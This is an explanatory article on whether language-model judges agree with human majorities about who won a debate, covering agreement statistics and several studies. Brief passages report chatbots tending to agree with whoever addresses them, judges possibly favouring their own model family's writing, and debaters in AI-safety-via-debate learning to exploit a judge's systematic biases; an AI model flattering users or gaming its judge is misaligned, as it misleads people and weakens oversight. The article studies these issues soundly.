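# Do LLM judges agree with human majorities about who won a debate, and how can this be tested?

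## What is compared: a model's verdict and an audience's majority

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores an argument or names the winner of a debate. Researchers use LLM judges because finding people, paying them and waiting while they read is slow and expensive. A model can replace human judges only if its answers resemble theirs, and the usual standard is the answer most of them would give.

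Suppose two students debate whether cities should ban private cars from their centres, one for the proposition and one for the opposition. Ten people read the transcript and say who argued better. Seven name the proposition and three the opposition. Each answer is a verdict. The ten readers are the panel, a sample from a larger audience, such as all the adults in a city. The proposition's vote share is 70%, which is more than half, so it is the panel's majority. It may not be the audience's majority, because a sample of ten can favour a different side from the audience as a whole.

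A language model gets the same transcript and question, and picks the opposition as the winner. This verdict differs from the panel majority's but matches that of three of the ten readers.

### How a model reaches a verdict

An LLM judge needs a transcript, an instruction and a fixed format for its reply. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) used a typical setup. Two models argued opposite sides of a question, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. After four rounds, the judge received the transcript. The judge was gpt-4-0125-preview, a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to weigh clarity, evidence, rebuttals, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence, then score both sides and announce a winner in a format that a program could read.

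Each pair of models debated every topic twice, swapping places for the second debate. One side of a question may be easier to argue, and a judge may show an order effect, which is a change in verdict caused by who speaks first or last, or by which side the prompt lists first. A model therefore had to win both debates to win the topic. Llama-2-70b debated the smaller Llama-2-13b on 25 topics. The larger model won seven, the smaller won none, and on the other 18 neither model won both debates.

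LLM judges can also grade each answer separately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this single-answer grading, where the judge gives one answer a mark out of ten, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. With either method, the judge can also receive a reference solution to check against. When two answers are graded separately, comparing their marks still gives a winner.

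### What the verdicts are for

Moniri and colleagues wanted to rank nine language models by having them debate, without the expense of human voters. A judge's choices can also measure persuasiveness, or how well a model's arguments win over readers. The two purposes overlap more than one might like. Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge may favor a model that seems more factual over one that is more factual, and add that human voters have the same weakness.

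In AI safety research, the verdict is also used to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) in which two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to raise its chance of winning. The method is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, and it relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to assess only that last point.

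Irving and colleagues recognized that people could not judge every debate. They suggested training a model to predict the human verdict, and checking it by having the model and a person judge the same debate. If the model's predictions consistently differ from human verdicts in some way, the debaters will learn to argue in ways that win the model's verdict.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had model judges, including Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5, label a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems as correct or incorrect. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Debate produced better labels than consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no difference in the other two. They could score the judges because the problems have a ground truth,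 a correct answer known independently of any vote. A debate about car bans has no ground truth, so researchers ask people instead.

### Measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the percentage of debates on which two verdicts are the same. It depends a good deal on whether those verdicts come from a model and one person, a model and a panel's majority, or two people. In the car debate, ten readers split seven to three for the proposition, so only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of readers agree, or 53%. A model that picks the proposition as the winner agrees with 70% of the readers and, on this debate, fully with their majority. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the larger group. The human baseline, which is how often one person agrees with the other people who rated the same debate, belongs next to any figure for a model,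 provided both use the same kind of comparison.

Raw agreement also includes matches that would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each side. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level; a negative value means that the raters agree less often than chance would have them do. Here are 100 invented debates with a model's verdicts set against the panel majorities:

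| | Majority: proposition | Majority: opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: proposition | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Model: opposition | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model's verdict matches the panel's majority in 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 debates, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.80. The proposition wins 60% of debates by the model's verdicts and 50% by the panels' majorities. By chance, both would favor the proposition in 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of debates and the opposition in 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, so the chance agreement, Pe, is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

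Raw agreement can still be 80% when the proposition usually wins. For example, the model and the majority might each pick the proposition in 88 of 100 debates, agreeing on the proposition in 78, agreeing on the opposition in 2 and differing in the other 20. Chance alone would then give agreement of 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%, so kappa falls to 0.05. A program that always printed "proposition" would reach 88% agreement on these debates, with a kappa of exactly 0.

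The same thing happens in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 shared answers were "yes". When the shared answers were rebalanced to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77, though agreement was still 88%. Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy because it would overrate a judge that defaults to one verdict. But a low kappa may reflect a set of debates that one side mostly won as much as a poor judge. A careful study therefore reports the raw agreement rate, kappa and the share of debates each side won.

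Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the disagreement observed among the raters and De is the disagreement expected by chance. According to *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, alpha allows missing ratings as long as at least two people rated each item. If a long series of debates all split seven to three, with each side winning half of them, 21 of the 45 pairs of readers disagree within each debate, so Do is 0.47. Two votes drawn at random from the whole series differ half the time, so De is 0.50 and alpha is about 0.07. Agreement among the readers is barely above chance even though every debate has a clear winner, and such divided votes also limit how well any judge can do.

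Kendall's tau compares two rankings and suits studies that rank debaters. It takes every pair of ranked items, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Moniri and colleagues reported a related measure, the share of pairs in opposite orders, when they compared their GPT-4 ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. The share was 0.0833, or three of the 36 pairs that nine models make, which is equivalent to a tau of 0.83. The rankings match closely, but a judge can get many single debates wrong and still put the debaters in the right order, as long as its errors do not favour any of them.

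### From chatbot answers to debates

Much of the confidence in model judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which both of the later debate papers above cite. They collected answers to 80 questions from six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. The early-2023 version of GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with an individual human 85% of the time on the first round of questions, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, its agreement with humans was 87%.

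These figures leave out ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places. Of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a human, 859 remained. With all of them included, agreement was 66%, against 63% between humans. Two random judges would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them, so kappa is roughly 0.70 for the 85% figure and roughly 0.49 for the 66% figure.

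An appendix to the same paper compares GPT-4 with the majority of the human votes on each question. GPT-4 matched the majority in 85% of untied cases and individual humans matched it in 90%, though each person's own vote counts towards the majority. This measure is the closest to the question about debates, and it puts GPT-4 slightly below the average person, whereas the pairwise figures put it slightly above. The difference arises because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, agreement between pairs of humans can understate how well people do, as the car debate illustrates.

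In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) asked how far such results extend to other tasks. They ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their benchmark of 20 datasets of human ratings. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o as of June 2024, had an average kappa of 0.28 on the tasks with categorical answers, but its kappa varied very widely between those tasks.

| What people rated | GPT-4o's kappa | One person against the pooled human answer (kappa) | Agreement among the people (alpha) |
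|---|---|---|---|
| Which output follows an instruction | 0.84 | not available | not available |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Replies in chats between assigned characters | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Replies in chats about set topics | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Safety of a chatbot's replies (990 conversations) | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o did best on pairs of outputs designed so that one follows the instruction and the other does not. It did worst on safety, partly because the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". Disagreement among the human raters explains some of the low scores but not all of them. On the chats between assigned characters, a single person's ratings matched the pooled answer well and GPT-4o's did not, while Mixtral-8x22B, an open model that ranked below GPT-4o overall, reached 0.58. Bavaresco and colleagues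 concluded that a model judge should be checked against human ratings for each particular task before it is used. Newer models have since replaced all 11, so the individual scores are dated. The advice is less likely to become dated, because nothing in the results suggests that doing well on one task guarantees doing well on another.

None of the 20 datasets contains debates, and there is reason to expect debates to be harder to judge than chatbot answers. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened. Some pairs were as uneven as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. Agreement on a debate between well-matched sides should therefore be closer to 70%. The LLM judges were also more prone to order effects on writing and humanities questions, which most debate motions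 resemble, than on mathematics and coding questions.

A tester can swap two chatbot answers in the prompt and ask again, but swapping two debate speeches would make them incoherent, because the second replies to the first. Moniri and colleagues had to run a new debate with the roles exchanged, which changes the words as well as the order. Many readers will also have made up their minds about a topic like car bans before the debate starts, whereas readers seldom hold strong views about a travel post on Hawaii, one of the writing tasks Zheng and colleagues set.

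Moniri and colleagues directly compared human and model verdicts on debates in a small test. Three student volunteers each read 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b, and their verdicts matched those of gpt-4-0125-preview on 43, 41 and 38 of them, an average of 81%. This is similar to the agreement rate for chatbot answers, but it comes from only three readers and one pair of debaters, and it measures agreement with individuals rather than with a majority.

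Researchers draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some think model judges already match people well enough to replace a human panel. Others think models and people weigh arguments differently, so their disagreements are systematic and will not average out. Still others reject the majority as the standard, because the side most people prefer may not have argued better or told the truth.

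## The view that model judges already match people well enough

The case for model judges starts from the fact that people who read the same debate often disagree about who won. In the debate about car bans, three of the ten readers disagreed with the majority, and nobody would drop them from the panel for that. If competent readers regularly differ from the majority, it seems unfair to expect a model never to do so. On this view, a model is good enough once it agrees with the group as well as one more person would.

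Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the most recent version of this argument in *AltRA-Test*. Where there is no ground truth, researchers judge the quality of human ratings by how well the raters agree with each other. A model's agreement with the majority means little without a human baseline, so Omar and colleagues replace one human rating with the model's and check whether agreement within the panel falls. They accept a small loss because models are much cheaper than people. By default, disagreement may rise by up to a tenth.

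Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) add in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that some errors are worse than others. In their example, a website's model for flagging abusive comments matches a panel's majority only 80% of the time. That figure counts missing a comment that 90% of people would flag the same as missing one that 60% would flag, although the first error is worse. For questions with no objective answer, they recommend comparing the model with each rater separately and averaging the results. If raters split 55 to 45 on a debate, a model that picks the less popular side then scores 45 instead of 55, which is a small loss.

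Models do not always meet even this standard. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of 201 pairings of model and dataset, 71 passed with one standard prompting method, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each model. The result depended mainly on the task, so the argument needs evidence from debates specifically.

### Scores for 631 opening speeches

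Much of that evidence comes from *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), which used 631 speeches on 76 topics. IBM researchers had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and automatic systems produced the other 479. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote whole speeches, while other programs strung together arguments that people had written. The speeches averaged about 600 words. Fifteen experienced raters scored each one from 1 to 5, according to how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech to support the topic".

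Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models nearly the same instructions. The models ranged from small open ones to leading systems of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

The first measure of agreement applies the "one more person" argument. It uses a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Sternlicht and colleagues took every pair of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches and averaged their kappas to get a human baseline. They then replaced one rater in each pair with the model, then the other, and averaged the kappas again.

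The second measure, Kendall's tau, shows how closely a model's ranking of all the speeches matches their ranking by the mean of the fifteen human scores. Sternlicht and colleagues consider it more robust than the first measure, because even the raters who qualified for the first had few speeches in common.

On kappa, some models did as well as people, and Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-72B did better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly on both measures. The larger models ranked differently on the two measures. Two small Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had higher kappas than the much stronger GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. Larger models generally did better on tau, although o3, one of the most advanced models tested, did badly.

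The measures differ because kappa depends on the scores themselves and tau only on their order. Here are invented scores for four speeches:

| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Speech 3 | Speech 4 | Weighted kappa with the person | Tau with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Weighted kappa is calculated by dividing the average gap between two sets of scores by the gap expected by chance, then subtracting the result from 1. Judge A scores every speech one point too low, and the gap expected by chance is 1.5, so its kappa is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33. Judge B's average gap is 0.5 and the gap expected by chance is 1.25, so its kappa is 0.60. Judge B has the higher kappa even though it reverses one of the six pairs of speeches and Judge A orders all six correctly.

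Like Judge A, the stronger models in the study rank speeches much as people do but give lower scores. Scoring too low is the less serious error when the question is who won, because a judge that marks both sides a point too low still names the right winner. Tau is therefore the more relevant measure for debates. Yet the finding that models match people rests on kappa, while Sternlicht and colleagues used tau to compare the models with each other.

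The low scores matter because they were not spread equally across speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. The gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments, and other strong judges showed a similar pattern. Low scores for GPT-2 are understandable, since one of its speeches, on fuel tax, includes the phrase "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". But the question is whether models match people, and people scored such speeches more generously.

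Sternlicht and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Stronger models may be more decisive and exaggerate the distance between good and bad speeches. The other explanation is that each human score is an average over fifteen people, which smooths out extremes, while each model's score is not averaged. Averaging can account for a narrower spread of human scores, but not for the two-point gap, because averaging the ratings of each speech first does not change the mean of all the human ratings of GPT-2's speeches.

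The difference between model and human scores matters most when a person debates a machine. On average, people rated the experts' speeches a little over half a point above GPT-2's, while Qwen-2.5-72B rated them about 2.5 points above. Both prefer the experts overall, but people should still rate a fair number of individual GPT-2 speeches above an expert's, and Qwen should rate hardly any that way. When both debaters are human, or the same system wrote both speeches, most of this difference should cancel out.

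Nobody knows whether the same holds for modern machine-written speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches. Five judges, the best from each model family, all rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the result doesn't show whether the judges agree with people. The GPT-4.1 speeches have tidy paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches are transcripts of people talking. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have rewarded style, and that judges from the GPT-4.1 series may favour their own writing.

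The study also leaves out most of what a debate involves. Every speech is an opening speech in support of its topic. Nobody replies, so the judge never has to decide whether a rebuttal succeeded or which side won.

### Choices between two arguments for a plastics ban

Choosing the better of two arguments is closer to naming a winner. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (February 2026), Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues present a method for generating arguments step by step. They used GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to judge the results, and checked that judge by having 288 people choose between pairs of arguments.

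The researchers selected 50 pairs from 5,000 generated arguments, all in favour of a total ban on single-use plastics. Each participant read ten pairs and picked the more persuasive argument from each, with no ties allowed. About 58 people judged each pair, and the order of the two arguments varied between participants. The pairs fell into three groups, based on how far apart GPT-5-mini's earlier comparisons had placed the two arguments.

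| | All 50 pairs | Small gap (17) | Medium gap (17) | Large gap (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel's majority | 72.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Two people agree with each other | 56.0% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Average vote share of the majority's choice | 65.2% | 67.2% | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the people | 0.118 | 0.164 | 0.031 | 0.160 |

Bamberger and colleagues describe the 72.0% as substantially higher than the 56.0%, but the 72.0% is agreement with a majority and the 56.0% is agreement between individuals. As in the car debate, a majority is easier to agree with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. Three people labelled each text, and the models' alpha was on average 0.08 higher against the majority's label than against individual people's labels.

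The proper human baseline for GPT-5-mini's 72.0% agreement with the majority is the 65.2% in the third row, which is how often one person picks the majority's choice. The model agreed with the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs, and a typical participant would have done so on about 33. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's rate runs from roughly 58% to 83%, so its lead could easily be luck.

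Bamberger and colleagues also report a leave-one-out comparison, taken from an earlier version of Omar and colleagues' test. They removed one participant at a time and found that GPT-5-mini's choice matched at least as many of the remaining people as the removed person's choice did 84.1% of the time. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because ties count in the model's favour, and the two tie whenever they choose the same argument. The model loses only when it picks the less popular argument and the person picks the more popular one.

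A coin flip would score about 67% on this measure. It loses a comparison when it picks the less popular argument and the removed person picks the more popular one. The coin picks the less popular argument half the time and the removed person picks the more popular one 65.2% of the time, so the coin loses about 33% of comparisons. A second person drawn at random would score about 78%, because two people disagree 44% of the time and the second person is on the less popular side in half of those cases. GPT-5-mini's 84% is therefore about six points better than a typical person's score. That is a respectable result, but much less dramatic than it first appears.

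The same arithmetic gives some support to Resnick and colleagues' point about how much errors matter. GPT-5-mini went against the majority on 28% of the pairs and lost 15.9% of the comparisons, so the majority's average vote share on those pairs must have been about 0.159/0.28, or 57%. It was about 68% on the pairs where the model agreed with the majority. The model's misses were mostly close calls, where over 40% of the panel made the same choice as the model. This is probably the best evidence for the view that current disagreements do little harm.

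It is still evidence about one topic and one judge. Both arguments in each pair supported the ban, so participants could not simply favour the side they already agreed with, as a real debate audience can. The arguments also did not respond to each other. Agreement among participants was low, with an alpha of 0.118, so there was little shared judgment for a model to match. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2, because below that level the panel may have no shared judgment worth preserving.

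GPT-5-mini did not match the majority much more often on the pairs it judged clear-cut, either. It matched on 12 of the 16 pairs it had placed far apart (75%) and on 24 of the other 34 (71%).

### Three volunteers and 50 full debates

An older and smaller study had people judge whole debates with rebuttals. In 2024, Moniri and colleagues recruited three volunteers, who agreed with the model judge, gpt-4-0125-preview, on 38 to 43 of 50 debates, or 81% on average. One debater, Llama-2-70b, was much larger than the other. If it was plainly better, any sensible judge would have picked the same winner, and the agreement would be weak evidence that the model judges as people do. The judge is long out of date, but the same concern applies to newer studies.

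The detailed results suggest that the mismatch between the debaters was not the main reason the volunteers agreed with GPT-4. GPT-4 picked the larger model as the winner in 32 of the 50 debates, so a volunteer who always chose the larger model would have agreed with GPT-4 on only 32, fewer than any of the real volunteers did.

The topics are a more likely explanation. On 18 of the 25 topics, GPT-4 gave both debates to the same side, whichever model was arguing for it. On "Is there really a Santa Claus?", for example, the side that spoke second won both times. A volunteer who ignored the arguments and always voted for the side GPT-4 tended to favour on each topic would match both verdicts on those 18 topics and one of the two on each of the other seven. That makes 43 of the 50 debates, the same as the best real score.

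This is an upper limit, since no volunteer would share GPT-4's leanings on every topic. But it means the volunteers could have reached 81% agreement with the model largely by sharing its opinions, or by finding the same sides easier to defend, without weighing the arguments in the same way. The three totals are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. There is also no human baseline, because there is no figure for how often the volunteers agreed with each other.

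### Whether one good reader can stand in for a majority

Even if better evidence showed that a model judges debates as well as one typical person, that would only justify using it in place of one panel member. Most people who use LLM judges want to replace the whole panel, but researchers recruit panels because one reader is an unreliable guide to what most people think.

If an audience splits 65 to 35 on every debate, which is close to the average in the plastics study, one reader drawn at random picks the same winner as the majority 65% of the time. The majority of three readers does so 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 72% of the time, and the majority of fifteen does so 89% of the time. By this rough comparison, GPT-5-mini's 72% makes it about as accurate as the majority of three readers. A researcher who replaced fifteen readers with it would get the winner wrong in more than one in four debates,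 up from about one in nine.

Resnick and colleagues call this kind of figure a rater equivalence, meaning the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the model. It can be low even for a model that beats most individuals. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, compared a GPT-5 judge with 36 people. The judge's ratings tracked the group's mean better than those of 29 of the 36, yet its rater equivalence was only about two. This can happen because each person's ratings have many quirks, which partly cancel out when even two people's ratings are averaged.

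Adding more model judges helps less than adding more people. In the advertising study, larger groups of people came much closer to the overall mean, while averaging several model judges brought only modest gains. Sternlicht and colleagues combined all their judges with a tau above 0.5 and got no improvement. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) offers a reason. It tested model judges on debates in which the debating system looks up sources, and found that leading models often agreed strongly with one another. This was partly because they came from the same family and were trained on the same data, so fifteen such models do not provide fifteen independent judgments.

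An average over many items can also hide where a model goes wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond correlation*, using models that are now superseded. In one test, five people and Claude 3 Sonnet read each of 10,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Over the whole set, the model looked as good as a person, because its alpha with the human majority was 0.72 and the people's alpha with each other was 0.70.

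Elangovan and colleagues then sorted the items by how much people agreed. On the most divided items, the model's alpha was 0.37 and the people's was 0.04. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same answer, the model's alpha was 0.83 and the people's was 1.00. That comparison is a little unfair to the model, since those items were selected for perfect human agreement. But the model contradicted a unanimous panel on 11% of the items, and human disagreement can't explain those errors. Elangovan and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4's 2023 verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, which are closer to debate verdicts.

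When two readers disagree about who won a debate, any verdict, even a random one, matches one of them. A model tested mostly on close debates will therefore look about as good as a person, almost regardless of how it judges. The plastics study had many close pairs, so its result would be more convincing if GPT-5-mini had also matched the panel on a good number of lopsided ones.

Elangovan and colleagues also note that people's errors tend to be random, so a different panel would make different ones, whereas a model's tend to be systematic. Kappa and alpha were designed with random errors in mind. Two judges could each match the majority on 72% of debates, with one erring in both directions on close debates and the other marking down every debater who sounds like GPT-2. Only the first will still rank the debaters roughly as people would.

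## The view that models and people weigh arguments differently

An LLM judge can agree with the audience about who won most debates and still apply a different standard, for example by marking down every debater of one kind. Researchers who distrust LLM judges think this usually happens, and that most tests are too easy to reveal it.

Suppose one reader of the debate about car bans cares mostly about evidence and another cares mostly about vivid stories. If the proposition has both the better statistics and the better stories, both readers vote for it, and nobody can tell from their votes that their reasons differed. They disagree only when one side has the better statistics and the other has the better stories.

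Suppose that in 70 of 100 debates one side has both the better evidence and the better stories, and in the other 30 one side has the better evidence and the other has the better stories. A judge that goes by evidence and an audience that goes by stories will then agree on 70% of the debates, close to GPT-5-mini's 72% agreement with the majority in the plastics study.

A judge that made random errors could reach the same rate, but all 30 of this judge's errors favour the side with better evidence, and they will recur with a new panel. To show that models have a different standard, researchers therefore need a pattern of cases where the model disagrees with most people, not just with one person. The gap between model and human scores for GPT-2's speeches is one such pattern, though GPT-2 is an old system.

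### Replies that changed a poster's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, looked for such patterns in ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a delta to a reply that changes their mind. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 replies that earned a delta without further discussion and paired each with a reply to the same post that earned none. Both replies in a pair address the same claim and person, so an easy topic can't explain why one succeeded.

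Eight models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to the much newer GPT-5.5, read each post with one reply at a time and decided whether the reply had changed the poster's view. In the main condition, the prompt told the model that it was the poster. The models were wrong about 41.1% to 46.1% of the replies, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The error rates and the kappas contain the same information because exactly half the replies had earned a delta. Chance agreement is therefore 50% whatever the model answers, and kappa is 1 minus twice the error rate. If a researcher used these answers to pick the winner in each pair, and tossed a coin whenever the model accepted both replies or rejected both, the pick would be right for 54% to 59% of the pairs.

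The models had similar error rates but made different kinds of error. GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B were resistant, meaning they mostly erred by rejecting replies that had persuaded the poster. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 were receptive, meaning they mostly erred by accepting replies that had not persuaded the poster. MiniMax-M2.5 erred about equally in both directions.

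| Model and prompt | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 38% | 27% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as the poster | 57% | 44% | 43.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as the poster | 84% | 75% | 45.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 46.8% |

A model's general resistance or receptiveness to arguments matters less in a debate, where the judge has to name one winner, because it affects both sides equally, just as scoring every speech a point too low does. The more serious problem is that all these models accepted successful replies only slightly more often than unsuccessful ones.

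The last row of the table comes from a second prompt, which told the model to act as an outside observer and predict the poster's reaction. All eight models became resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 80% of the replies under the first prompt and 20% under the second, and it gave the same answer both times for only 41% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster accepts more replies because they address it directly, which fits the known tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model's apparent standard therefore depends partly on its instructions. Debate judges normally act as observers, so the results from the first prompt may not apply to them.

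### The cues that people and models respond to

Chen and colleagues estimated how features of the text changed a reply's odds of succeeding, first with the posters and then with the eight models together. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, posters | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
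| Novelty (few words in common with the post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The strongest cues, length and links, worked in the same direction for the posters and the models. The clearest difference was novelty, which helped a reply with the posters and hurt it with the models. Assertive wording helped slightly with the posters and made no measurable difference to the models.

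Two of the other reported differences are weaker than they sound. Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to formatting, but the two odds ratios are almost the same. The models' result was statistically significant and the posters' narrowly missed significance, but there were eight times as many model verdicts. They also report that models, unlike people, were easier to persuade when the original post contained many words like "I" and "my". The design more or less guarantees a difference, because every post appears equally often with a successful and an unsuccessful reply. Nothing about the post alone can therefore predict which reply persuaded its author.

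GPT-5.1 also sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average. These made up only 1% of the total, or about 60 replies, so the human figure could easily be 12 points too high or too low. There is more data on credibility. About 15% of replies combined all three appeals, and these persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models. But half of the models accept replies too readily, which raises the models' average for every kind of reply, so this gap may have little to do with credibility. The same tendency makes the gap on emotion more striking, because emotional replies persuaded models less often than posters.

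The kind of claim made no difference. Agreement was about as low for claims of fact as for claims about values or policy.

### One poster is not a majority

But a delta records one person's change of mind, and a majority might have reacted differently. Some of the labels are also doubtful. If the poster changes their mind later in the discussion, the first reply gets no delta, and a small concession gets the same mark as a complete reversal.

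Chen and colleagues didn't ask other people to predict the deltas, so their study has no human baseline. In the plastics study, agreement between participants was equivalent to a kappa of about 0.12, which gives a rough idea of what a baseline might be and is in the middle of the models' range. The tasks differ, but evidently two people can agree this little about closely matched arguments. A kappa of 0.1 or 0.2 with a single poster is therefore poor evidence that a model judges arguments by a different standard than people do.

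The result on novelty is harder to attribute to unpredictable posters, who would weaken any link between wording and success but wouldn't reverse it. It still deserves some caution, because when Chen and colleagues ran a larger regression with 40 overlapping measures of the text, no measure reliably predicted the posters' verdicts, though several predicted the models'.

A panel of several dozen people reading the same replies could settle the matter. If novel replies that the models rejected persuaded most of the panel, unpredictable individuals could no longer explain the disagreement. The panel should also be asked which reply was better argued, since a reply can change someone's mind without being the better argued one.

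### Whether models share a way of judging

Chen and colleagues' second argument is that the models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, while GPT-5.5's kappa with the posters was 0.178.

The lowest kappa, 0.190, also understates how much the two models overlapped in which replies they accepted. GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted four fifths. With acceptance rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.22. The reported value implies that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM accepted and 71% of those that GLM rejected.

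The agreement figures alone don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models share a way of judging that people lack. Two models that always named the majority's winner would also agree with each other more than with a single reader, who sometimes votes with the minority. It would count against the models if they agreed with one another on winners that most people reject.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* comes closer to testing this because its human labels come from official annotators rather than debate participants. The data cover 4,000 replies by eight debating systems on 100 topics. Annotators marked whether each reply gave the right amount of information, was accurate and well supported, stayed relevant and was clear. Six models, released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and May 2025 (Claude Opus 4), scored the replies on the same four qualities.

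Within model families, scores correlated at an average of 0.84 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On every quality except clarity, the six larger models' scores correlated with each other at about 0.65 to 0.91. Judges built on the small Llama-3.1-8B correlated with those six at only 0.17 to 0.27, and barely more strongly with each other. If models share a way of judging, it is limited to the larger ones.

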